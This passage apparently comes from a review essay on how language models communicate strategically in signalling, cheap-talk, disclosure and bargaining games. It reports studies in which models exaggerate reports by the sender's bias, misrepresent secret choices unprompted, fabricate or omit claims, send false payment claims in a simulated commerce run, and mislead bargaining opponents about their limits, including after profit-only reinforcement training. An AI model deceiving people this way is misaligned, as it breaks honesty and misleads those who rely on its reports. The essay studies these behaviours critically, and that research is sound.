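None of these studies lets a model announce a signalling scheme, see the state and then decide whether to follow the scheme. The letter game would be a simple way to test this. A model would announce how often it will recommend strong and weak students, and the employer would read the announcement. The model would then write letters for several hundred students, one at a time, with the announcement still in view. The gap between the announced and actual false-report rates would measure how closely the model keeps to its scheme.

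The experimenter would also need to give the model a random number for each student. Otherwise, a model asked to recommend half of the weak students may fail because it is bad at randomizing rather than because it broke its commitment. With the random numbers on record, the experimenter could count how many weak students the model recommended when it should have refused them under the scheme.

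## Messages that cannot be checked: truthful, exaggerated or coarse

Most advisers never announce a signalling scheme. If the reader also can't check what they write, their advice is cheap talk. Cheap talk conveys nothing in the letter game, but it can convey some information when sender and receiver want nearly the same thing, and Crawford and Sobel worked out how much.

In the standard version of their game, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses a number as its action and wants it to match the state. The sender knows the state and wants the action to exceed it by a fixed amount *b*, the sender's bias. A stock analyst, for example, might want investors to value a company slightly above its true worth. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal action.

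### Why vague claims work when precise ones fail

Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose the receiver believes every number it reads. A sender who sees 0.5 will report 0.6. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the sender will report 0.7 instead. A receiver who expects that will subtract 0.2, and so on. Whatever the receiver subtracts, the sender gains by adding another 0.1, so precise reports are not credible.

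Now suppose the sender can say only "low" or "high", and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the states that the word covers. Splitting the scale at 0.5 doesn't work. The receiver would choose 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high", and a sender at 0.45, who wants 0.55, would say "high". The split has to come at a state *t* where the sender doesn't mind which word it uses, which means that its ideal action, *t* + 0.1, lies halfway between the two responses:

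*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = 0.3.

The receiver then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, so it says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The coarse claim is credible because even the smallest possible exaggeration would push the action too far above the one the sender wants.

The same reasoning shows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* at 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is longer than the whole scale, so two is the maximum. In general, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message, also always exists.

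The average losses when *b* is 0.1 are as follows.

| What the receiver learns | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0 | 0.010 |
| Which of two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Both players do best when the receiver learns the exact state, so this sender would choose complete honesty if it could commit to a scheme. The professor in the letter game, by contrast, uses commitment to mix in false recommendations. This sender is vague only because the receiver would not believe more precise messages from a sender who is free to exaggerate.

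### Twelve thousand messages

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B as senders. Each model saw the same 200 states, written to six decimal places, at five levels of *b* and with three prompts, for a total of 12,000 messages.

The neutral prompt gives the state, the bias and both players' payoff formulas, and asks for one short message with no explanation. The payoff prompt tells the model to maximise its own payoff and says that the model wants an action close to the state plus *b*. The honesty prompt calls the model an advisor and says that "accurate and honest communication is important", but also gives the sender's payoff formula.

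A program called a decoder plays the receiver, in place of a model or person. It estimates the average state behind each message, as a rational reader who knew the sender's habits would. If the message contains a number, as 98.4 percent did, the decoder uses a straight-line fit between the stated numbers and the true states. Otherwise it uses a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The decoder learns from four-fifths of the messages and estimates the states behind the remaining fifth, rotating until every message has an estimate.

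Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed the states, biases, prompts and hypotheses before collecting any messages. They expected messages to become less informative as *b* rose, and to be less informative under the payoff prompt than under the honesty prompt. They also expected models to reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. To measure informativeness, they divided the scale into 20 bins and computed the share of uncertainty about the state's bin that a message removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

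### The state plus *b*

The table shows the results for all four models and all three prompts together. The last two columns give the slope and intercept of the straight line that best predicts the reported number from the state. An honest sender would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

| *b* | Intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Models' informativeness | Slope | Starting value |
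|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

With no bias, the models reported the state truthfully. With a positive bias, they typically reported the state plus *b*, so a model that saw 0.50 with a bias of 0.08 would report about 0.58. They did not pool states into intervals. Their messages became less informative as *b* rose, as theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than in equilibrium. At *b* = 0.12, they still conveyed more than four times the equilibrium amount of information. Claude was the most informative, averaging 0.97 over the positive biases, and hardly responded to *b*. Gemini was the least informative at 0.78.

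Hasani Balyani and colleagues call this over-revealing and attribute it to "excess truthfulness" from instruction training. But the models' reports, though informative, were false by almost exactly the amount that the sender would like the receiver to be wrong. The benchmark's main measures don't detect this error, because a sender who always adds 0.08 conveys as much information as one who adds nothing.

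This also affects the comparison of prompts, because the nearly equal informativeness under the payoff and honesty prompts doesn't show whether the honesty prompt stopped the exaggeration. It probably didn't, because if models had reported the exact state under the honesty prompt and added *b* under the other two, the combined starting value at *b* = 0.12 would be around 0.09, well below the 0.13 in the table.

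Asking people for numbers may encourage exaggeration, since a single number can't easily express a vague message like "somewhere above 0.3". Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this idea on human senders, who also tend to add an amount to the truth. When they let senders write free text, receivers' actions followed the truth more closely. The models in the benchmark could also write words, but they almost always chose a number, perhaps because the prompt had just shown them one with six decimals.

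### Two faulty instruments

The benchmark's original tools would have hidden the main result. The decoder's printed algorithm uses only embeddings, which barely capture the value of a number such as 0.0592. That decoder put the models' average informativeness over the positive biases at 0.30, close to the equilibrium average of 0.32, so the models would have appeared to play almost exactly the equilibrium. The problem became clear in the zero-bias condition, where the models reported the exact state but the decoder recovered only 53 percent of the variation in it, far below the 80 percent the plan required.

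The count of intervals, which was meant to be the main test of over-revealing, also failed. It was about two for every level of *b*, including zero. In the current version of the paper, Hasani Balyani and colleagues explain that the penalty for extra intervals was so large that the program could never find more than two. They have corrected the penalty and now require any program that counts intervals to find the right number of steps in artificial data.

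The evidence for over-revealing therefore comes from a backup measure, a replacement decoder and a line fit that the plan included only as a diagnostic. These changes are easy to defend, and the pattern is clear in the numbers the models wrote, but fixing the design in advance gave less protection than it might seem.

### Telling exaggeration from coarsening

To see how the patterns differ, suppose *b* is 0.1 and the sender sees a state of 0.4 on one occasion and 0.7 on another.

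| Sender | Message at 0.4 | Message at 0.7 | Action of a receiver who knows the sender's habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "0.4" | "0.7" | 0.4, then 0.7 |
| Constant exaggeration | "0.5" | "0.8" | 0.4, then 0.7 |
| Coarse | "High" | "High" | 0.65 both times |

If a sender always exaggerates by the same amount, a receiver who knows that amount can subtract it and recover the exact state, but no receiver can do so from a coarse message such as "high". An analyst should therefore check separately how far reports are from the truth and how well a well-informed receiver could recover the state from them.

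A straight-line fit is enough for the first check but not for the second. If the receiver responds to the coarse sender with 0.15 or 0.65, a line fitted to those actions has a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0.185, which could be mistaken for a mixture of exaggeration and caution. Plotting the actions against the states would show two flat steps. A coarse sender can also appear precise by reporting a random number between 0.3 and 1 for every state in that range. If higher reports don't go with higher states within that range, the reports are less precise than they look.

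Exaggeration also destroys information when its size varies unpredictably. If a sender adds either 0 or 0.2 at random, a report of 0.6 could mean 0.4 or 0.6. Something like this seems to have happened at *b* = 0.12. The decoder's average squared error there was 0.0103, less than a third of the equilibrium figure of 0.0352. But the error would have been about 0.004 at most if models had only alternated between reporting the exact state and the state plus *b*, so either the reports were more scattered than that or the decoder misread some of them.

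The upper limit of the scale also causes real coarsening. If a sender adds 0.12 to the true state but never reports above 1, it sends the same report for every state from 0.88 up. This would lower the slope of the fitted line to 0.96, which accounts for part of the drop to 0.90 in the table.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, predicts much the same pattern for senders who dislike lying. Senders in low states give inflated but distinct reports, while those in high states all give the highest report. The receiver expects the inflation and is not fooled on average. The sender has to inflate anyway, because the receiver would discount even an honest report.

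The penalty for lying stops the escalation. Suppose a lie of size *x* reduces the sender's payoff by *kx*² and the receiver subtracts *d* from every report. Away from the ends of the scale, the sender minimises (*x* − *d* − *b*)² + *kx*². The receiver's correction is right only if *x* = *d*, which happens when *d* = *b*/*k*. With *k* = 1, the sender would therefore add exactly *b*, as the models did. A sender that faced no penalty and expected the receiver to believe every number would also add *b*, which is a simpler explanation.

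If the receiver corrects for a sender's exaggeration, the sender is lying but deceives no one. *Truth and Deception* (2026) builds this distinction between lying and deceiving into a formal model of reporting.

### Telling models how many intervals to use

After the planned run, Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested four newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. As a hint, they also told all eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the intervals begin and end. In a control condition, they overstated the number by two, so no equilibrium with that many intervals existed. The table shows how often the message named the correct equilibrium interval, as a range across the four positive biases.

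| Model | Right number in the hint | Wrong number in the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four original models | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models can clearly do some of the mathematics, because finding the boundaries requires calculation when each interval is 4*b* wider than the last. But they relied on the hint for the number of intervals, and when it was wrong, they rarely went back to the true equilibrium. They seem to have built the partition that the prompt described rather than one they had already worked out themselves.

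Following the hint could also hurt the sender. At *b* = 0.01, the reasoning models revealed the state truthfully when they had no hint, and the sender's loss was about 0.0001. The hint moved them to the seven-interval equilibrium, where the sender's loss is 0.0034. A payoff-maximising sender would have ignored the hint if the receiver read its messages correctly.

### When nobody asks the model to mislead

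A sender can also misreport something it has done. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a version of Matching Pennies. The model secretly chooses A or B, then writes a free message to another player, who chooses next. The model gets 20 points if the choices match; otherwise the other player gets them. The secret choice serves as the state, since only the model knows it. A model that has chosen A can gain by writing "I've decided to choose B", because a player who believes this will pick A to avoid a match.

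The main prompt tells the model twice to earn as many points for itself as it can, and never mentions lying or deception. Taylor and Bergen call the resulting deception "unsolicited" because the model gets a goal that deception helps it reach, but no instruction to deceive. They then changed the game to make misrepresentation less useful or less acceptable, and ran each version 144 times per model.

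| Change to the game | Models that misrepresented their choice significantly less often |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| Both players can get their best outcome together | 4 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that "lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |

All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions. Changing the order of play gives the most convincing comparison, because it keeps the payoffs the same and only makes the message arrive too late to matter. A model that merely mixed up A and B would do so equally often in both orders.

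The cooperative game, Stag Hunt, is a less useful comparison because a cautious player has a motive to mislead there too. In 244 trials, models said they would take the cooperative option but took the safe one, and in 66 they did the opposite. With the moral reminder, GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choice, but Llama 3 70B still did so fairly often.

The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50 percent, which is also the best rate against a rational opponent. Lying every time would be as informative as honesty, since the opponent could reverse every message, just as a receiver can subtract a constant exaggeration. If a model lies half of the time, the opponent learns nothing from its messages. A model that wrote A or B at random would have the same rate, though, and Taylor and Bergen say that showing strategic play would take much stronger evidence. A human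 rater and a language model classified the messages, and a second person settled disagreements. Only messages that named a choice could count as false, so a model that avoided the subject would have a low rate however little it revealed.

Models trained to reason were more sensitive to the incentive. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B and Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model, misrepresented their choices in Matching Pennies much more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, and their rates also differed more between conditions. Across 17 models, scores on two reasoning tests correlated with this sensitivity at 0.53 to 0.59 in four of six comparisons. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 showed no regular pattern. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent ones reason better, so current models may misrepresent their choices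 more often than these did.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model lies. In Matching Pennies, Llama 3 70B misrepresented its choice significantly less often when Taylor and Bergen told it that the other player could also see both players' points. An opponent who knows the payoffs has reason to distrust the message, so the sender has less to gain from lying.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated sustainability game announce what they will do next turn and whom they will attack. When the agents had no permission to lie, 44 percent of their announcements turned out false, compared with 65 percent when they had it. Some agents may have changed plans between turns rather than lied, which can't happen in Taylor and Bergen's main game because the model chooses before it writes.

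### Honesty, obedience or a missed incentive?

A model may report the exact state because it avoids false statements, because it is following an instruction, or because it missed that another report would earn a higher payoff. Adding *b* is ambiguous too. A message of just "0.62" could mean "the state is 0.62" or "choose 0.62", and a recommendation to choose 0.62 isn't a lie. The payoff prompt also gives the model this number almost directly, since it describes the model's preferred action as close to the state plus *b*.

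Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models understood the game by asking them for each player's ideal action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. They conclude that Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini demonstrably understood the game, although only Claude reached their target of 95 percent. They suspect that Llama was merely echoing the state it had read, but a pure echo would have no shift, and Llama's reports were shifted upward, with a starting value of at least 0.05 across the positive biases.

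Even a perfect score shows only that the model knows what each player wants, not that it has considered how the receiver will react. The prompts leave out that every state is equally likely and that the receiver knows *b*, and a sender needs both facts to work out the equilibrium. If the model assumes that the receiver will trust its message, reporting the state plus *b* is strategic, because it gets the model exactly the action it wants.

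Telling the sender how the receiver will respond would remove much of this ambiguity. If the state is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, for example, the prompt could specify that the receiver will either choose whatever number it reads or subtract 0.1 first.

| Sender | Receiver believes the number | Receiver subtracts 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always adds *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
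| Works out which report pays best | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The receiver who subtracts 0.1 separates all three. A report of 0.5 would still not show whether the model is honest or has missed the incentive. A control without a receiver would help. In this control, the model picks a number, a computer subtracts 0.1, and the model's payoff depends on how close the result is to 0.6. A model that picks 0.7 can do the arithmetic.

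Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, made a similar comparison with people. The same participants played communication games and did a reporting task with no opponent. In the games they also advised a teammate, and their advice revealed what they expected the other side to do. Most of the truthful messages about private information were best replies to those expectations, and truthfulness in the solo task predicted little about behavior in the games. Asking a model to predict the receiver's action before it writes would provide similar evidence, although the question might make its messages more strategic.

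To separate honesty from obedience, the experimenter would also vary the instruction. A model that reports 0.5 only under the honesty prompt is probably obeying it. Honesty is the better explanation if the model picks 0.7 in the version without a receiver but still reports 0.5 to a receiver when told to maximise its own payoff.

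## Evidence that can be checked: omission and fabrication

Many real claims are only partly checkable. An employer can confirm an applicant's exam results but not their enthusiasm, and rarely has time to confirm everything. An applicant who wants to mislead the employer can make a false claim and hope nobody checks it, or leave out an awkward fact. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models choose between these options.

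### Claims, checks and penalties

Each game of MixTalk has four steps:

1. Chance draws 12 attributes in the small version or 24 in the large one, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver has a tool for checking half of them.
2. The sender sees every value. It lists the attributes it wants to claim, gives a value for each and adds a short persuasive statement. Every claim costs something, whether true or false.
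3. The receiver reads the message and may run a few checks, between two and eight depending on the version. Checks also cost something, and some tools are unreliable.
4. The receiver estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

The receiver earns more the more accurate its estimates are. For some attributes, the sender does best if the receiver's estimate is exactly right, and for the others, if it is as high as possible. Both players know which attributes are which, what everything costs and how the attributes are correlated.

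If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender's persuasion score for the whole game drops to zero, and the deduction for making claims still applies. The receiver gets full marks for accuracy.

The game has three versions, set in recruitment, medical insurance claims and used-car listings, that differ only in the names used. For example, the same attribute is a coding test score in the recruitment version and the car's mechanical condition in the used-car version.

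A rough calculation shows how strongly the penalty discourages lying. Suppose there are 12 equally important attributes, an applicant's true coding score is 1, and the receiver guesses 2 for anything left out. Claiming a 4 instead of saying nothing raises the applicant's persuasion score by half of one-twelfth, or about 0.04. If the score would otherwise be 0.60, the lie raises the expected score only if the chance of being caught is below about 6.5 percent. A receiver who reliably checked three of the six checkable attributes at random would catch the lie half the time. Omitting an attribute carries no such risk, and neither does lying about one the receiver has no tool to check.

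### What counts as omission or fabrication

Mahmud and colleagues measure a sender's behaviour by comparing its list of claims with the true values. Let *w* be an attribute's importance to the sender and *D* the distance between its claimed and true values.

- Omission = the sum of *w* over all attributes the sender did not claim.
- Fabrication = the sum of *w* × *D* over the checkable attributes it claimed.
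- Exaggeration = the sum of *w* × *D* over the uncheckable attributes it claimed.

Omission in this sense includes facts that the sender left out only because claiming them cost too much. Other classifications are narrower. The grading instructions of *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using models, count silence as concealment only if it concerns a material fact that the model knew. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) limits "strategic omission" to withholding information that would undermine the model's objective. Comparing how often a sender leaves out low values and high ones could bring MixTalk's measure closer to these definitions.

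The fabrication measure also misses some falsehoods because it scores only the listed values. The sender is prompted to give plausible real-world reasons for what it omits, such as privacy or paperwork that isn't ready, and an invented reason doesn't affect the score. The prompt also includes the instruction that the model "must engage in persuasive communication to maximize your payoff", so the experiment doesn't test whether models mislead unprompted.

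A false claim in MixTalk is unlikely to be an innocent mistake, because the sender's prompt contains the true values. Intent is harder to judge in longer tasks. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between models running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, and about two-thirds of those contained a false factual claim. The sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its own bank ledger, and in 73 percent of cases it had read the ledger within the previous day. But the main judge model found no confirmed intent to deceive in the 131 false-claim emails that had a summary of the sender's reasoning. The summaries may leave out intentions, so this doesn't show that the claims were honest mistakes.

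### Five models, five styles

Mahmud and colleagues tested five models in every pairing of sender and receiver, with 90 games per pair. The payoffs in the table are averages over both versions of the game, but the measures of style come from the small version.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
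| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The two strongest senders, Grok and Kimi, made claims about almost every attribute, and many of those claims were false. GPT-5-mini made most of its misstatements about attributes that the receiver couldn't check. GPT-4.1-mini left out half of the attributes by weight and reported the rest truthfully.

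Mahmud and colleagues call Gemini passive because it omitted so much and wrote unconvincing statements. Gemini was also the judge, and it rated its own statements about 1 out of 5 for cogency and every other model's above 3.7. But it fabricated as much as Kimi in the small games. Gemini earned slightly less this way than GPT-4.1-mini, which was completely honest about the attributes it claimed.

Lying was not very profitable overall. The best senders earned only 0.06 more than GPT-4.1-mini, and some of that difference probably came from making more claims and arguing better. In the large games, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook it. Mahmud and colleagues report that Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often.

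The style scores are useful for comparing models but are not percentages. In the large games, Kimi's omission score was 0.54, which leaves attributes with a total weight of 0.46, yet its fabrication and exaggeration scores add up to 0.60. The distance *D* must therefore sometimes exceed 1.

### Are good senders bad receivers?

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". They rank the models in each role by Bradley–Terry ratings, which turn head-to-head results into a score for each model. For Grok, Kimi, GPT-5-mini and Gemini, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. GPT-4.1-mini comes last in both, and including it raises the correlation to 0.1. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

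GPT-4.1-mini's failure as a receiver is also weak evidence about its judgement. In the small games, its estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, but it spent more than three times as much on checks.

The best choice of model also depended on the opponent. In the small games, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver were each the best reply to the other. In the large games, at least one side of every pairing could have done better by switching to another model.

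### Regret against the best play seen

Nobody can calculate the best possible message in MixTalk, because the sender can write anything and the receiver can respond in many ways. Mahmud and colleagues therefore measure how far each model fell short of the best play in the tournament. For a sender *S* facing a receiver *R*, the regret in one game is

(highest payoff any of the five senders earned against *R* in that game) − (payoff of *S*).

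They average this over the 90 games, then report the average for the receiver against which *S* did worst. Sender regret ranged from 0.10 for Grok to 0.17 for Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini.

A sender with low regret may still be far from optimal, since all five senders may have missed a better strategy. Regret can also be high for a sender that chose as well as it could. Suppose five identical senders bluff in every game, and each bluff independently earns 0.8 half of the time and nothing otherwise. Each sender averages 0.4, but the best result among the five is 0.8 in about 31 of every 32 games. Each sender therefore has an average regret of about 0.38, entirely because of luck.

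### The same pair with no checks and with full checks

Mahmud and colleagues tested how checking affects the sender by running Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver under three sets of rules. They plot the results but don't list the numbers.

| Rules | What changes | Grok's main behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No checks, and claims are free | Much more fabrication and exaggeration |
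| MixTalk | Some checks, and claims cost something | A mixture |
| Disclosure | The receiver sees the true value of anything the sender claims | Very little fabrication, more selective omission |

The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

This pattern makes sense because a false claim is useless if the receiver automatically sees the truth. The sender can then mislead only by choosing what to mention. But the results come from one pair of models, and the cheap-talk rules both make claims free and remove the working checks. Free claims encourage the sender to claim more, which gives it more chances to say something false. Running the game with free claims and working checks would separate these effects.

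### Why omission survives full checking

The unravelling argument predicts that omission should disappear once the receiver can verify every disclosure, because a sceptical receiver treats silence as bad news. Grok instead omitted more when every disclosure could be verified. MixTalk drops several of the assumptions behind the prediction, and the most important is probably that the receiver is sceptical.

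Suppose an applicant's coding score is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the receiver guesses 2 whenever the score is missing. Applicants with a 3 or 4 disclose their scores, and the rest stay silent. Unravelling starts only if the receiver then lowers its guess for missing scores.

The receiver's prompt discourages inferring a low value from silence. It recommends estimating an omitted attribute from the known links between attributes and any check results. If the receiver has no relevant information, it should "fall back to the prior default for that attribute". A receiver could still treat silence as relevant information, but the models hardly did. Their estimates of missing attributes were only slightly below the prior average in the small games, and some models' estimates were no lower than that average in the large ones. Hiding every below-average value is a good strategy against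 such a receiver. Jin, Luca and Martin found that human receivers are also often too trusting when a sender stays silent.

Claim costs are another reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, the seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the seller earns the quality that the buyer expects. If proof costs 0.6, sellers with quality 4 disclose, and then those with quality 3 do too. The buyer then pays 1.5 when a seller stays silent. A seller with quality 2 would earn only 1.4 by disclosing, so unravelling stops there. In MixTalk the costs are public, so the receiver could work out which values weren't worth claiming. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies senders whose costs are private, and finds that uncertainty about these costs can lead senders to disclose bad news systematically.

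Good news about one attribute can also be bad news about another. In the recruitment story, strong evidence of leadership tends to go with slower delivery of work, so an applicant may prefer not to mention it. The standard rules also let the receiver check only half of the attributes. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that when senders can prove only part of what they know, many patterns of partial disclosure are possible, depending on how the receiver interprets messages that nobody sends.

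MixTalk keeps the assumption that the receiver knows the sender has the information. The sender can't credibly pretend not to know its own coding score, so a fairer test of unravelling would keep the disclosure rules, make claims free and tell the receiver nothing about how to interpret missing information.

### Bargainers who shade the truth

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a setting in which the other side can't check anything. Language models haggle over groceries such as rice, salt and bananas. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously make an offer and write a message. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.

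In some games, one side was given both reservation prices, and the other was given only its own and the range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then used the conversation and both prices to rate the informed side's honesty about its own price from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 1 means misleading but not technically false, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. GPT-5.2 also rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting).

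In the table, the first number in each pair is for games with an informed seller and the second for games with an informed buyer. The last column gives the uninformed side's share of the available gains, where 0.5 is an equal split.

| Model | Honesty of informed side | Credulity of uninformed side | Uninformed side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
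| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 0.58 / 0.64 |

All five models misled their opponents about their own limits. Outright lies were rare. In one game where neither side knew the other's price, an Opus seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30.

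Lying doesn't seem to have helped. The uninformed side got the larger share in every case, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed players opened with extreme offers and informed players conceded towards those offers. Knowing the opponent's limit may have led the informed side to make realistic offers too quickly.

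This result may be specific to the bargaining format. In the auctions in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), all the agents knew how the traders' values and costs ranked, and some also got the exact figures. For all four models tested, giving exact figures only to sellers raised the sellers' share, and giving them only to buyers lowered it.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share of the gains, with a reward that ignored honesty. They trained either the buyer or the seller against an untrained opponent, using GRPO and a related algorithm called CISPO. The table gives the results for games in which only the trained side knew both reservation prices. The price change is given as a fraction of the gap between them.

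| Trained side | Algorithm | Price change in its favour | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

A drop of 0.35 equals one step down the scale in about a third of games. The untrained seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 when it faced a trained buyer, so a small part of the drop may reflect how the conversation went or how the judge rated it.

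The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's reservation price. The buyer's average payoff fell from 0.63 to −0.03, although the buyer could always have refused and bought on the open market. The share of games that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. When one model trained by playing both roles against itself, the total gains also fell in some conditions because the two sides more often failed to agree.

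It is less clear that the models learned to lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the trained model's language stayed bland while its offers became more aggressive. In a game about salt, the untrained seller wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. A version trained by self-play wrote that it was looking for a fair price that benefits both parties and asked for $7.00, when the buyer's limit was $6.17. The judge sees both the offers and the words, so a more aggressive offer can make the same words look more misleading. Having a judge rate the messages without the offers would show how much of the drop comes from the model's wording.

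### Giving the secret away

Models can also fail by revealing too much. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* with a party game called The Chameleon, and later added newer models to the study. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three know the secret word, but not who else knows it. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't know the word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is right, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret word. The other three win only if they find the chameleon and it guesses wrong.

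A good clue shows the other informed players that you know the word but doesn't reveal it to the chameleon. Even if every clue is uninformative and everyone votes at random, the team wins 23 percent of games, because it picks the chameleon one time in four and the chameleon then guesses the word wrong 15 times in 16.

The table shows the results of 100 games per model, with GPT-5 as the chameleon.

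| Informed players | Found the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the word | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

Most of the teams found the chameleon more often than chance, but their clues revealed the word. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 in both roles, the chameleon guessed the word about 85 percent of the time from the first informed player's clue alone.

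Karabag and colleagues also prove that a team can do better than by staying vague. Each player's clue rules out some of the words, and the chameleon, who doesn't know the secret word, may rule it out by mistake. With four players and 15 words, this strategy guarantees the team a win rate of about 33 percent. But the players have to agree on the code in advance, which the real game doesn't allow, so 23 percent is the fairer benchmark.

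Telling the models to be cryptic barely helped. Llama's win rate against a copy of itself rose only from 6 to 7 percent. The chameleon guessed the word less often, but the informed players found the chameleon only half as often, because cryptic clues made it harder for them to recognise each other. Karabag and colleagues then adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with concealment. This raised Llama's win rate to 11 percent and Qwen's from 11 to 18 percent, both still below the 23 percent win rate for saying nothing useful.

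### When do models reveal, and when do they withhold?

The results seem to conflict partly because the honesty score in the bargaining games depends on whether claims are misleading, while the Chameleon results depend on how much another player can infer. A seller that always overstates its limit by a dollar is dishonest, but a buyer who knows the habit can still work out the limit. The models that added *b* to the state in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game behaved in much the same way.

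The models also seem to withhold more when they can easily see which fact hurts them. In MixTalk, the prompt labels the attributes the sender wants estimated highly, and the sender can hide a low value by leaving it off a list. In The Chameleon, clues aren't labeled, so the player has to predict what a rival will infer from a word, and can't stay silent without looking suspicious.

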